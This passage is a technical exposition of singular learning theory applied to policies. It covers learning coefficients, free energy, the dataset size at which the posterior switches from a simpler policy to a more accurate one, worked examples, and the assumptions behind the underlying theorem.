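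Schwarz measures fit at the parameter that fits the data best, whereas Watanabe's formula uses w₀, the parameter with the lowest true loss. When Schwarz's assumptions hold and the model contains the truth, the two total losses differ by about d/2 on average. In other models the gap can be much larger, and Watanabe warns against substituting one for the other. Since w₀ and λ are unknown, he proposes estimating F by the average total loss under a posterior with β = 1/log n. This average has the same two leading terms as F.

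Watanabe defined λ for the best parameters in the whole space, and Lau and colleagues extended the definition to any local minimum. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) says this extension made the theory more practical, because researchers rarely have access to a global minimum.

Elliott and colleagues carry the formula over to regret. Their theorem, which holds under conditions on the task and on w₀, states that the evidence of a small region behaves like

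exp(−nβG_n(w₀)) × n^(−λ) × (log n)^(m−1)

The inverse temperature β multiplies the regret but not the coefficient of log n. It moves the cutoff to 1/(nβ), which adds only a constant, λ log β, to the penalty. Doubling all rewards therefore doubles the regret term but adds λ log 2 to the penalty.

The proof has to handle noise in G_n that can be much larger than the cutoff. By the central limit theorem, the error in G_n is roughly normal with a size of order 1/√n. With 10,000 trajectories that is about 0.01, a hundred times the cutoff of 0.0001. Watanabe's data all come from one distribution, but the trajectories here may come from many policies. Elliott and colleagues therefore use Aleksandr Lyapunov's version of the theorem, which allows the terms to have different distributions as long as none of them dominates. They show that this version holds for whole sets of parameters at once.

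They then use Hironaka's theorem to write the regret near a best policy as a product of powers, G = u^(2k), where u^(2k) is short for the whole product. In these coordinates the empirical regret is

G_n = u^(2k) − u^k ξ_n(u)/√n

where ξ_n is a random function whose size does not grow with n. The factor u^k is, up to its sign, the square root of the regret. The noise therefore dies away as the regret approaches zero. Where the regret is 1/n, the noise is about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n, the same size as the regret itself. After multiplication by n it shifts the exponent by an amount that stays bounded, so it changes the constant in F and leaves λ alone. The same form holds at a local minimum that satisfies the theorem's conditions, with regret measured from its value there.

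The last step repeats the volume calculation in each patch of coordinates. The patch with the smallest λ dominates, and parameters far from w₀ contribute exponentially little.

In the two-move example, the noise shrinks as the number of trajectories grows. Suppose the coin flipper collects 100 trajectories. The empirical regret of a policy that goes right with probability p is 4p(1 − p) times the share of trajectories with one move each way, plus 4p² times the share with two moves right. At p = 0 this is zero on every record, so the estimate for the best policy has no error. A typical record has 50 trajectories with one move each way, which gives a free energy of about 5.3. A record with 45, which is one standard error lower, gives 5.2. With 10,000 trajectories, a deviation of one standard error changes the free energy by only 0.01.

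### Why counting parameters fails

Schwarz's penalty is correct for regular models, in which different parameters always give different distributions and the loss curves upward in every direction from its minimum. Watanabe points out that models with layers or hidden variables generally don't meet these conditions, and he calls them singular. For instance, if a hidden unit in a neural network has outgoing weights of zero, its incoming weights have no effect on the output. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) states that neither Schwarz's criterion nor Akaike's is valid for singular models.

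Watanabe gives a small network with three parameters whose loss, measured from its minimum, is (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Counting parameters would give a coefficient λ of 3/2. In one of his coordinate patches, the loss becomes a²b⁴(1 + c²), with a volume factor of |a|b². The ratios are (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for a and (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4 for b. No patch gives a smaller ratio than 3/4, so λ = 3/4, half the value from counting parameters.

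Sometimes λ is just half the number of parameters that matter. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 18 parameters that compresses six inputs into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. In one solution, the network represents the six inputs as the corners of a hexagon. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 parameters that matter, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In another solution, the network leaves out one input and represents the other five as a pentagon. The three parameters for the missing input are then also free to vary, so λ = 14/2 = 7. The pentagon has a higher loss than the hexagon, 0.069 against 0.048.

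The gap between λ and half the parameter count is much wider in larger networks. The layer sizes that Elliott and colleagues list for their cheese network give about 197,000 parameters, half of which is 98,500. Their average estimates of λ range from 28, for a policy that moves up or left at random, to 329, for one that heads for the cheese. At n = 1,000, Schwarz's penalty would be about 680,000 for both policies, while λ log n would be about 190 for the first and 2,300 for the second.

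*Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) replaces half the parameter count, d/2, with λ when choosing between causal diagrams, and notes that the penalty is strictly smaller wherever λ < d/2. Singular models are usually described by this inequality, but it can fail at a boundary. The policy with one error probability has d = 1 and λ = 1, so parameter counting penalizes it too little.

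### One policy, several penalties

Two settings of a network can produce identical behaviour and still have different λ. Suppose a policy depends on two weights only through the product w₁w₂², and its regret is the square of that product, w₁²w₂⁴. The settings (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) both make the product zero, so they give the same policy. Near the first, the regret is about 0.06w₁² and λ = 1/2. Near the second, it is about 0.25w₂⁴ and λ = 1/4. In a region that contains both settings, the smaller λ governs the free energy, and with enough data, most of the region's posterior weight is on parameters close to the simpler representation, w₂ = 0.

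The penalty therefore applies to the policy's representation as well as its behaviour. Elliott and colleagues see signs of this late in training, when the estimated λ drifts down while the policy hardly changes.

λ can depend on how a network maps weights to action probabilities. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse, such as replacing w by 2w or by w + w³, but the network's map often has no such inverse. If the error probability is p = s² for some weight s, a regret of 2p becomes 2s², and λ falls from 1 to 1/2. With p = s⁴, λ is 1/4. A uniform prior over s concentrates probability near p = 0, so the network in effect changes the prior over policies. Elliott and colleagues note that the prior affects the free energy only through a constant. That holds for smooth, positive priors over the weights, but the corresponding prior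 over policies can have infinite density at some points, which changes λ.

λ measures how hard a policy is for one particular network to represent, which may differ from how complex the policy looks to a person. Lau and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a model with one weight w between 0 and 1 computes w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a random lookup table. At w = 0 the model gives the lookup table, and the squared error there grows as w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. At w = 1 it gives the simple function, with λ = 1/2, so the lookup table is simpler for this model to represent.

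They offer the example partly in reply to Joar Skalse, who had objected that it is circular to explain a network's preference for simple functions by its preference for low λ. They accept the point, but call their own example contrived. They suggest that the weights of a real network are more like the source code of a program than a dial between two ready-made answers, so λ might track a more general kind of simplicity. They leave this for future work. A policy with a low λ is therefore not necessarily one that a person would find simple.

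### Description length

MacKay's equivalence between short messages and high marginal likelihood carries over to singular models. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) consider a sender who first transmits parameters and then the data, encoded using those parameters. The sender picks the parameters from a finite grid with tolerance ε. A grid point that represents a volume V(ε) takes −log V(ε) nats to specify, or about λ log(1/ε), where one nat is about 1.44 bits. The error in the parameters lengthens the message about the data by up to nε.

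A finer grid makes the first part of the message longer and the second part shorter. The sum λ log(1/ε) + nε is smallest at ε = λ/n, which is again of order 1/n. The total is then λ log n plus a constant. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, when the model contains the true distribution, a code of this kind exists with the same log log n correction as in the free energy.

Lau and colleagues describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error tolerance that is already small. For the cheese network, halving the tolerance is estimated to take about 28 more bits for the random up-or-left policy and 329 for the cheese policy.

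For policies, only the first part of the message is still a message length. The term −log V(ε) is the length needed to specify a policy to within a regret of ε. But exp(−regret) is not a probability distribution over trajectories, so the regret term is not the length of any message, and β has to set the relative weight of the two terms.

The theory also predicts that, for a fixed tolerance in the loss, the number of bits needed per weight when rounding a network's weights grows in proportion to λ. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on open language models from the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights at many points in training and recorded the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over a large range of training steps, the results fit a straight line in the estimated λ with an R² of 0.98.

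That agreement is encouraging but somewhat weaker than it sounds. The estimated λ and the required precision both rose during training, and two quantities that rise together often fall near a line. The fits also leave out some of the training points. The paper sometimes describes the number of bits as growing linearly and sometimes the number of grid values, while the theory predicts linear growth in bits. The main limitations stated in the paper are that λ estimates are sensitive to sampler settings and probably differ from the true values.

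### Flatness

An older idea is that a solution is simple if it lies in a flat part of the landscape, where the loss rises slowly in every direction. The usual measure is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For regular models, a standard approximation named after Pierre-Simon Laplace gives

F ≈ nL_n(w₀) + ½ d log n + ½ log det H

where L_n is the average log-loss on the data. Flatness appears in the last term, which does not grow with n. If G = aw², raising a from 1 to 100 adds ½ log 100 = 2.3 to the free energy once and for all. A difference of 1/2 in λ adds the same amount every time n grows a hundredfold.

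In singular models the last term diverges. For G = w⁴, the second derivative at the minimum is zero, so its logarithm is minus infinity. Lau and colleagues note that two papers from 2018 used this formula to explain why training favours wide minima, even though log det H is undefined for neural networks. Loss still trades against volume in singular models, but with λ in place of d/2.

Curvature also depends on how the weights are scaled. In a network with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it changes the Hessian but not the function the network computes. The rescaling is smooth and invertible, so it does not change λ.

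This stability comes from taking the limit of ever smaller tolerances, which a learner with finite data never reaches. Suppose G = w⁴ + 0.01w². Strictly, λ = 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates close to zero. But with 100 trajectories, the share of the prior below the cutoff is 0.31, almost the same as for w⁴ alone. It doesn't match the share for the quadratic term alone until about a million trajectories. At realistic sample sizes, this policy's penalty would be closer to ¼ log n.

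*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the limit by estimating the volume at a chosen tolerance. The method needs few samples and also works away from local minima. However, rescaling the weights changes the volume at a fixed tolerance, but not λ.

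## The dataset size at which the preference switches

The regret term of the free energy grows with the dataset size n, while the complexity penalty grows only with log n, so a simpler policy can be preferred at small n and a more complex one at large n. The preference switches at the dataset size where the two policies' free energies are equal.

### Subtracting two free energies

Take two local minima of the regret, one simpler than the other. The regret gap δG is the simpler policy's regret minus the complex policy's, and δλ is the complex policy's learning coefficient minus the simpler one's. Keeping only the two leading terms of each free energy,

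F(simple) − F(complex) ≈ nβδG − δλ log n

where log is the natural logarithm. The region around the simpler policy has more posterior weight while this difference is negative, which means while

δλ > (n / log n) βδG

Elliott and colleagues derive this inequality with β = 1. The critical dataset size n* is the point at which the two sides are equal:

n* / log n* = δλ / (βδG)

The ratio on the right is the extra complexity per unit of regret saved. Repeatedly replacing a guess for n* with the ratio times the logarithm of that guess converges to n* from any starting guess above e ≈ 2.718. With δλ = 5, δG = 0.05 and β = 1, the ratio is 100. Starting from 100, the next guesses are 461, 613, 642 and 646, and they converge to 647.

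| δλ / (βδG) | n* |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 36 |
| 100 | 647 |
| 1,000 | 9,118 |
| 10,000 | 116,671 |

n* grows slightly faster than the ratio, so halving the regret gap a little more than doubles the data needed.

For n above 1, n / log n has a minimum of e, at n = e. If the ratio is below e, the equation has no solution, and the formula favors the complex policy at every n. If the ratio is above e, there are two solutions. For a ratio of 3, they are 1.9 and 4.5. Only the larger solution marks a switch. The smaller one is an artefact, because log n is close to zero near n = 1 and the complexity penalty almost vanishes there. If the ratio is near e, n* is only a handful of trajectories, and a formula meant for large n isn't reliable at that size.

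The simpler policy's lead, δλ log n − nβδG, grows until n = δλ/(βδG), which is 100 trajectories in the example above. Up to that point, each new trajectory increases the complexity term, δλ log n, by more than it increases the regret term, nβδG. The lead then shrinks and reaches zero at 647 trajectories.

### Which pairs of policies switch

The preference between policies P and Q can switch only if one has lower regret and the other has lower complexity. Let δG = G(P) − G(Q) and δλ = λ(Q) − λ(P). The leading terms then give the following results.

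| δG | δλ | Policy with the lower free energy |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | P below n*, Q above it |
| positive | zero | Q at every n |
| positive | negative | Q at every n |
| zero | positive | P at every n above 1 |
| zero | zero | a tie, which the smaller terms decide |
| zero | negative | Q at every n above 1 |

If δG is negative, swapping the names P and Q reverses both signs and leads back to one of these rows.

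When the regrets are equal, the simpler policy is preferred however large n becomes, and the odds in its favor grow as n^δλ. With δλ = 1, they are about 100 to 1 after 100 trajectories and 10,000 to 1 after 10,000. A regret gap changes the odds faster, exponentially in n, so chance differences between the two empirical regrets can outweigh this preference for simplicity.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, use these sign cases to explain a puzzle in supervised learning. They train transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next output in sequences of example pairs that follow a hidden linear rule plus noise. Each sequence's rule comes from a fixed list of M rules, so the network can either memorize the list or use ridge regression, a general method that works for any linear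 rule. Memorizing gives a lower loss for every finite M, but its advantage shrinks as M grows.

For a short list, they expect memorizing to have both the lower loss and the lower λ, so training should go straight to it. For a medium-length list, memorizing should have the lower loss but the higher λ, so training should approach ridge regression first and then leave it. For a long list, memorizing should reduce the loss only slightly while adding a lot of complexity, so training should reach ridge regression and stay there.

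The results broadly match. Networks with M up to 128 ended up memorizing, but those with M between 16 and 128 approached ridge regression first. Networks with M of 362 or more stayed with ridge regression. The estimated λ of the memorizing networks rose with M and passed the value for ridge regression at around the M where networks began to approach ridge regression before memorizing.

Two findings fit less well. The estimated λ stopped rising above M = 32, which Carroll and colleagues call surprising. The formula implies that memorizing should eventually be preferred for any finite M, yet the networks with long lists never switched from ridge regression to memorizing. Limited capacity or too little training could explain this, but so could a real difference between gradient training and the posterior.

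### Ten contexts, worked exactly

The accuracy of the formula for n* can be checked on a small decision problem whose free energies can be computed exactly. The problem has ten equally likely contexts and two actions, A and B. Action A is right in nine contexts and B in the tenth. A wrong action incurs a loss of 1.

A context-free policy chooses B with the same probability p everywhere. It is wrong with probability p in nine contexts and 1 − p in the tenth, so its regret is

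0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

A ten-parameter policy has a separate probability pᵢ of choosing the wrong action in each context, and its regret is 0.1(p₁ + … + p₁₀). Both regrets use the same baseline, the policy that is right in every context, so the two classes are comparable. Give every probability a uniform prior between 0 and 1, set β = 1, and use the true regret in place of the estimate. The marginal likelihoods are then simple integrals of exponentials:

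Z(context-free) = exp(−0.1n) × (1 − exp(−0.8n)) / (0.8n)

Z(ten-parameter) = [(1 − exp(−0.1n)) / (0.1n)]¹⁰

Once n exceeds about 50, the exponentials inside the brackets hardly matter, and the free energies are close to

F(context-free) = 0.1n + log(0.8n)

F(ten-parameter) = 10 log(n/10)

| Trajectories | F, context-free | F, ten-parameter | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.7 | 16.2 | 1,800 to 1 for context-free |
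| 100 | 14.4 | 23.0 | 5,700 to 1 for context-free |
| 200 | 25.1 | 30.0 | 130 to 1 for context-free |
| 279 | 33.3 | 33.3 | about even |
| 300 | 35.5 | 34.0 | 4 to 1 for ten-parameter |
| 400 | 45.8 | 36.9 | 7,200 to 1 for ten-parameter |

The free energies of the two classes cross near n = 279. The preference switches fairly abruptly, from odds of ten to one for the context-free class at 244 trajectories to ten to one against it at 312. The evidence favors the ten-parameter class only after the crossing, but a policy drawn from that class's posterior already has the lower average regret from about n = 90.

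The leading-order formula predicts a much later switch. Each error probability adds 1 to λ, so the classes have λ = 1 and λ = 10. Then δλ/δG = 9/0.1 = 90, which gives n* = 571. At that dataset size, the true odds favor the ten-parameter class by about eight billion to one.

The formula goes wrong because it omits the constants. Written out in full, the free energies are

F(context-free) = 0.1n + log n − 0.2

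F(ten-parameter) = 10 log n − 23.0

The omitted constants favor the ten-parameter class by 22.8. The difference is this large because each pᵢ affects only a tenth of the trajectories. To count as good, each pᵢ only has to be within about 10/n of zero, compared with 1/n for an error probability that applied to every trajectory. The penalty for each pᵢ is therefore log(n/10), based on the data from its own context, rather than the log n in the leading-order formula.

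More data cures this error only slowly. With the constants included, the condition for a switch becomes

n / log n = (9 − 22.8 / log n) / 0.1

The correction is 22.8 / log n, and δλ is 9. If a smaller regret gap moved the switch to larger n while the constants stayed the same, the correction would fall to 10% of δλ only when log n reached about 25, which corresponds to roughly 10¹¹ trajectories. The formula describes how n* varies with δλ and δG, but the value it gives for n* can easily be off by a factor of two.

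### Prior odds, reward scale and parameters

The table assumes even prior odds between the two classes. Prior odds of ten to one for the context-free class move the switch from 279 to 312 trajectories, and odds of a thousand to one move it to 374. Odds of ten to one for the ten-parameter class lower it to 244. Each tenfold change in the prior odds moves the switch by only 30 to 40 trajectories here, because the odds enter the free energy through their logarithm. With a smaller regret gap, the same change would move it further.

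Prior odds for the simpler class can delay the switch but never prevent it, while prior odds for the complex class can remove it. The context-free class has its largest lead near n = 90, at about 6,000 to 1, so a learner whose prior odds for the ten-parameter class are stronger than that favors the ten-parameter class at every n. Elliott and colleagues note in a footnote that changing the prior in the two regions can delay or eliminate a switch. They also acknowledge that their equation for n* ignores the smaller terms, and they treat whether that is reasonable as an empirical question.

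The scale of the rewards, which acts through β, has a larger effect. In this problem, the exact free energies depend on n and β only through their product, so the preference always switches when nβ is about 279. If a mistake lowers the reward by 2, n* is 139, and if it lowers the reward by 0.1, n* is about 2,790.

The leading-order formula gives 248 and 8,100 for these two cases, so even its scaling is wrong. It drops the λ log β part of the complexity penalty along with the other constants. Restoring that part changes δλ log n to δλ log(nβ). The better procedure is to solve x / log x = δλ/δG for x and divide by β, which gives 286 and 5,713. These are still about twice the true values, but they scale correctly.

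The same correction removes the leading-order formula's false prediction that no switch occurs when a mistake causes a loss of 40. The ratio δλ/(βδG) is then 2.25, and the formula gives no switch when this ratio is below e. The exact free energies cross at about seven trajectories.

n* also depends on how the parameters set the probabilities. Suppose each error probability is the square of a parameter s, with s uniform between 0 and 1. This halves both learning coefficients, to 1/2 and 5, and the ten-parameter class takes over at about 107 trajectories instead of 279. The contexts, the actions, the costs and the available policies are all the same as before. A statement such as "this task needs 279 trajectories before the better policy wins" is therefore incomplete without the prior, the reward scale and the parameterization.

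### A switch in a small network

Chen and colleagues tested the prediction in supervised learning, using the six-input network described earlier. Its pentagon solution, which leaves out one input, has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.06874, while its hexagon solution has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. Dividing δλ = 1.5 by the gap in loss, 0.02055, gives 73, and the leading-order formula then gives n* = 445.

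They then add an estimate of the constants. Their prior is a normal distribution centred on zero, so it gives larger weights a lower density. The hexagon has larger weights than the pentagon, which raises its relative free energy by about 2.75. This moves the predicted switch to n = 601.

To find the actual switch, they drew ten datasets at each of several sizes and sampled from the posterior with a Monte Carlo method. They classified each sampled network by how many corners the polygon formed by its weights has and how many of its biases (constants the network adds to its outputs) are positive. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between n = 600 and n = 700. The classification became increasingly uncertain below n = 400, and they advise against reading much into the results there.

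The apparent close agreement depends on a factor of two. The paper's likelihood is proportional to exp(−½ × squared error), so the log-loss is half the squared error. But the calculation that gives 601 uses 0.06874 and 0.04819, which are averages of the full squared error, without halving them.

| Loss in the likelihood | Predicted n*, no constants | Predicted n*, with the prior's constant |
|---|---|---|
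| Full squared error | 445 | 601 |
| Half the squared error | 1,010 | 1,317 |

The theory predicted the switch almost exactly if the sampler used the full squared error. If the sampler used the likelihood as stated, the theory should have predicted a switch at a dataset size of 1,317, about twice the observed value. The appendix on sampling refers back to the stated likelihood, which suggests that the sampler used it.

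Even then, the theory might still be right, because the estimated constant covers only the density of the prior. It leaves out how steeply the loss rises around each solution, and a term of this kind had a large effect in the ten-context problem. Lowering the prediction from 1,317 to about 650 would take a further shift of about 6 in the hexagon's favor, which is quite possible given that the constants in the ten-context problem differed by 22.8. The experiment is good evidence that the posterior moves from a simpler solution to a more accurate one as data accumulate, but weaker evidence that the formula can predict the dataset size at which this happens.

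Chen and colleagues also show that when the posterior switches solutions several times in a row, each switch must add more complexity (λ) per unit of loss saved than the one before, because n / log n increases with n. A solution that reduces the loss too little for its complexity never becomes the most probable.

For example, one variant of the pentagon has a positive bias for the input that the network leaves out, which lowers the loss to 0.06180 but raises λ to 8.5, the same as the hexagon's. With the full squared error, the variant overtakes the plain pentagon at about n = 1,600, when the hexagon is already far ahead of both.

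### Gradient training on the same problem

For gradient training, Chen and colleagues used a fixed set of 1,000 examples. They started the network from slightly perturbed versions of a square solution, which represents only four of the inputs, to make transitions easier to see. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and each level stretch matched a known polygon solution. In the transitions they observed, the loss fell and the estimated λ rose, as the theory would suggest.

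The switches seen in training did not always match the posterior's preferences at 1,000 examples. Some runs went from a square to the pentagon and could then move to the pentagon's variant with the positive bias, although the formula with the full squared error still ranked the plain pentagon above that variant. No observed run went from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon already led in the sampled posterior.

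The likely reason is that gradient training moves in small steps, while the posterior's preference between two regions does not depend on how far apart they are. Chen and colleagues suggest that a switch may not appear in training if the regions are distant or separated by a barrier of high loss. They propose a more limited link, the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", under which every transition in training corresponds to a switch in the posterior at some dataset size. Their free energy curves support this for most of the transitions they saw. The analysis is inconclusive for two transitions between square solutions, because the predicted switches occur at such small n that minor changes in λ or the constants could remove them.

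The hypothesis is about which transitions occur, not when they occur. The dataset stayed at 1,000 examples in each of these runs, so a growing dataset cannot have caused the transitions. Even someone who knew n* exactly would not know how many training steps to expect before a transition.

### Switches to a simpler solution

Every switch described so far has gone from a simpler solution to a more complex one, but the reverse also occurs. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "Type-A" transition, in which loss falls and complexity rises, from a "Type-B" transition, in which loss stays the same and complexity falls.

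The leading terms alone cannot produce a Type-B transition. When two solutions have equal regret, the simpler one leads at every n above 1, so the posterior has nothing to switch from. The complex solution can lead at first only if the smaller terms favor it. Suppose its region starts with K times as much prior weight as the simpler solution's and the other constants are equal. The simpler solution gains a factor of n^δλ as data accumulate, so it takes over when

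n = K^(1/δλ)

If K is 1,000, the switch comes at 1,000 trajectories when δλ = 1 and at a million when δλ = 1/2. The complex solution starts with more parameter settings that are good enough, but loses them faster as the tolerance tightens.

The shape of the regret can have the same effect without any difference in prior weight. The regrets w₁²w₂² and w⁴ from the earlier table both have a minimum of zero, with λ = 1/2 and λ = 1/4 respectively. With equal prior weight on the two regions, the cross-shaped minimum of w₁²w₂² has the lower free energy until about n = 117, despite its larger λ. The simpler minimum of w⁴ has the lower free energy at all larger n.

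The best-known candidate for such a change in a trained network is "grokking", in which a network memorizes its training examples and much later learns a general rule that fits them equally well. Carroll and colleagues note that their trade between loss and complexity does not account for grokking, because complexity falls during it, but that the smaller terms could in principle. Nobody has a good way to calculate those terms for a large network, so for now they offer a possible explanation of grokking but can't be used to predict it.

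Complexity can also fall during ordinary training. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the estimated λ of a small language model and of a transformer trained on linear regression. They divided each run into five stages at the points where the estimate levelled off. The estimate fell during one stage of the language model's training and two consecutive stages of the regression model's.

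In the regression model, many weights in a layer that rescales the network's internal signals went to zero over those two stages. The output then no longer depended on many other parameters, and Hoogland and colleagues suspect this explains part of the fall in complexity. Over the same period, predictions kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. Loss and complexity fell together, so this was not a pure Type-B transition. It belongs in the sign table's row with positive δG and negative δλ, where the later solution should have been preferred from the start.

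Hoogland and colleagues point out that lowering λ at constant loss also lowers the free energy, but they regard a full theory of these stages as an open problem. Their observation explains the direction of the change but not its timing, because a simpler solution with the same loss would also have had the lower free energy earlier in training, unless the smaller terms offset the difference.

Gradient training may be slow enough to explain the delay. Training can reach a low-regret policy through one setting of the parameters and then drift towards settings that represent the same policy more simply. Elliott and colleagues saw the estimated λ of the cheese policy decline late in every run, which fits this account. The decline was gradual, so it looks more like this drift than a switch at a critical dataset size.

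## Assumptions behind the formula and where they fail

The free energy formula for policies, and the equation for n* that follows from it, depend on the theorem of Elliott and colleagues. The theorem has conditions on the network, the task and the minimum. Ordinary networks violate some of them, and tasks that involve chance violate another. Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem describes a limit of many trajectories, while a learner has one finite, noisy record.

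### Analytic regret and bounded parameters

The theorem requires the regret to be an analytic function of the parameters. In a task with finitely many states and actions, this depends only on how the network turns weights into action probabilities. The condition holds for networks built from sigmoid, GeLU or swish units, but fails for the network that Elliott and colleagues train on the cheese task, which uses ReLU units and max-pooling. ReLU has a kink at zero, and max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several inputs, has a kink wherever two inputs tie for largest.

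Hironaka's theorem requires the regret to be an analytic function of the parameters. Otherwise, the volume of low-regret parameters may not follow a power law. For example, the function exp(−1/w²), set to zero at w = 0, is infinitely differentiable but not analytic there. If this function is the regret and the prior on w is uniform between −1 and 1, the share of the prior with regret at most ε is 1/√log(1/ε). With ε = 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories, this share is 33% for 10,000 trajectories and still 23% for 100 million. The penalty therefore grows as ½ log log n, more slowly than λ log n for any positive λ.

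Kinks are a much milder problem. For a finite set of observations, a ReLU network divides its parameter space into finitely many pieces, and the regret is analytic within each one. Repeating the volume calculation on each piece would probably give the same kind of formula, so this looks more like a gap in the proof than an error in the conclusion.

The parameter space must also be compact, meaning closed and bounded. This guarantees that a best policy exists and that finitely many coordinate patches cover the space. Few people put hard limits on a network's weights, and even generous limits conflict with the next assumption.

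### A softmax network never reaches the optimum

Elliott and colleagues assume that the model contains an optimal policy. In the cheese grid, an optimal policy never steps away from the cheese, so it gives some actions a probability of exactly zero. Their network computes its probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each action and divides by the total. The exponential of a finite score is never zero, so every action keeps some probability. The network therefore has no optimal policy, though it can approach one if its weights are unbounded.

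The missing optimum does very little harm by itself. Suppose there are two actions, and θ is the score of the right one minus the score of the wrong one. The wrong action has probability 1/(1 + e^θ), which is 0.000045 at θ = 10. This would be hard to distinguish from zero with a few thousand trajectories.

The effect on the penalty is larger. The table assumes that regret equals the probability of choosing the wrong action. It gives the negative logarithm of the prior probability assigned to policies whose regret is within 1/n of the lowest attainable value.

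| Trajectories | Probability uniform from 0 to 1 | θ uniform from −10 to 10 | θ normal, standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 6.8 | 13.1 |
| 100,000,000 | 18.4 | 11.4 | 21.6 |

With a prior on the probability itself, the penalty grows steadily by 4.6 for every hundredfold increase in n, as in the formula with λ = 1. With θ limited to 10, the penalty grows at less than half that rate at first and reaches it only after n has passed e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With a normal prior and no limit, the penalty is roughly (log n)²/18 when n is large, so its growth keeps accelerating and no single λ describes that column.

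For a softmax network, λ is at best a local slope that depends on n and on the prior over weights. Such slopes can still rank policies by complexity, but a λ measured at one dataset size may be wrong at another. This matters for n* because its equation treats λ as a constant.

### Lucky trajectories

The theorem also assumes that no reachable trajectory earns more than the best expected return from its starting position. This holds in any deterministic environment. The starting position and the actions fix the whole trajectory, so some policy always produces it from that start, and it can't earn more than the best policy does. The cheese grid meets the assumption because only its starting position is random.

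The assumption fails when chance affects which state comes next. Randomness in the reward alone is not enough, because Elliott and colleagues compute the return from the expected reward for each state and action. Suppose a mouse's best action is to open a box that is full half the time. The mouse sees what is inside, which changes the state, and then collects 1 if the box is full or 0 if it is empty. The best expected return is 0.5, so the mouse's regret is −0.5 if the box is full and 0.5 if it is empty.

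In a deterministic task, the optimal policy's empirical regret is zero on every record. Here its total over n trajectories, nG_n, has a standard deviation of 0.5√n when the policy collects its own data, which is 5 after 100 trajectories and 50 after 10,000. The proof relies on the noise vanishing as the regret approaches zero, but here the noise persists even for the optimal policy.

Sometimes the formula still holds. Suppose we add a safe action worth 0.4, a policy chooses it with probability p, and the data collector chooses between the two actions at random. The true regret is then 0.1p. On a record of 1,000 trajectories, nG_n rises in a straight line from its value at p = 0, with a slope that averages 100 and has a standard deviation of about 23. Noise changes the slope slightly, but the good policies still lie within a distance of order 1/n from p = 0, so λ is 1, as it would be without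 noise.

If the safe action is replaced with a second box that is also full half the time, every way of mixing the two boxes is optimal, so the true regret is the same for all of them. But the totals for "always left" and "always right" differ by an amount with a standard deviation of √n. After 10,000 trajectories, they typically differ by about 100, which gives odds of e¹⁰⁰ in favor of whichever box happened to be full more often. With more data, the learner becomes more confident in a difference that doesn't exist. The formula fails here because it allows only bounded noise beyond the optimum's own nG_n.

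The assumption permits randomness that leaves the best return unchanged, such as scenery that varies from episode to episode. A floor on which the mouse occasionally slips violates it, because a run without slips has a higher return than average. Elliott and colleagues say that going further will need new techniques, and point to Nagayasu and Watanabe's 2022 work on models with more than one optimal distribution, in which the free energy gains a larger term. The two boxes are an example of this case.

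### Noise at a suboptimal minimum

The remaining condition, called relatively finite variance, concerns local minima that are not global. Write f(w) for the contribution of one recorded trajectory to the empirical regret of policy w, which is its regret times its importance weight. Near a minimum w₀, there must be a constant C such that

E[(f(w) − f(w₀))²] ≤ C × (G(w) − G(w₀))

The left side measures the noise in comparing w with w₀ on the data, and the right side is proportional to the true difference between them. So if two policies have nearly equal regret, their scores must also be nearly equal on each trajectory. Under this condition, noise shifts the exponent nG_n(w) − nG_n(w₀) by only a bounded amount in the region that matters.

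At a global minimum, the condition follows from the other assumptions if the weights have an upper limit. An optimal policy has f(w₀) = 0 on every trajectory, and for nearby policies f lies between 0 and some upper limit K. This means f² ≤ Kf. The average of f is G(w), so the average of f² is at most K × G(w). In the two-move example, no weight exceeds 4 and no regret exceeds 1, so C = 4 works.

This argument fails at a suboptimal minimum, where f(w₀) is not zero and the differences can have either sign. A simpler policy with higher regret is never a global minimum, so any comparison that could produce a switch includes at least one policy for which the condition needs a separate check.

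The check usually succeeds at an ordinary minimum. If a parameter moves a small distance s from w₀, each f changes in proportion to s, so the left side grows as s². The excess regret also grows as s² at a quadratic minimum, and as s at a boundary. In the ten-context problem, the excess regret of the context-free policy is 0.8p, and the left side is 2p² when the data collector picks actions at random, so C = 2.5 is enough.

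The condition can fail at degenerate minima, and Elliott and colleagues say that it must be verified there. Suppose a mouse can take either of two paths, which both miss the cheese and have a regret of 1. A policy takes the left path with probability s. Its true regret is 1 for every s, so the right side of the inequality is zero, but the estimates still vary with s.

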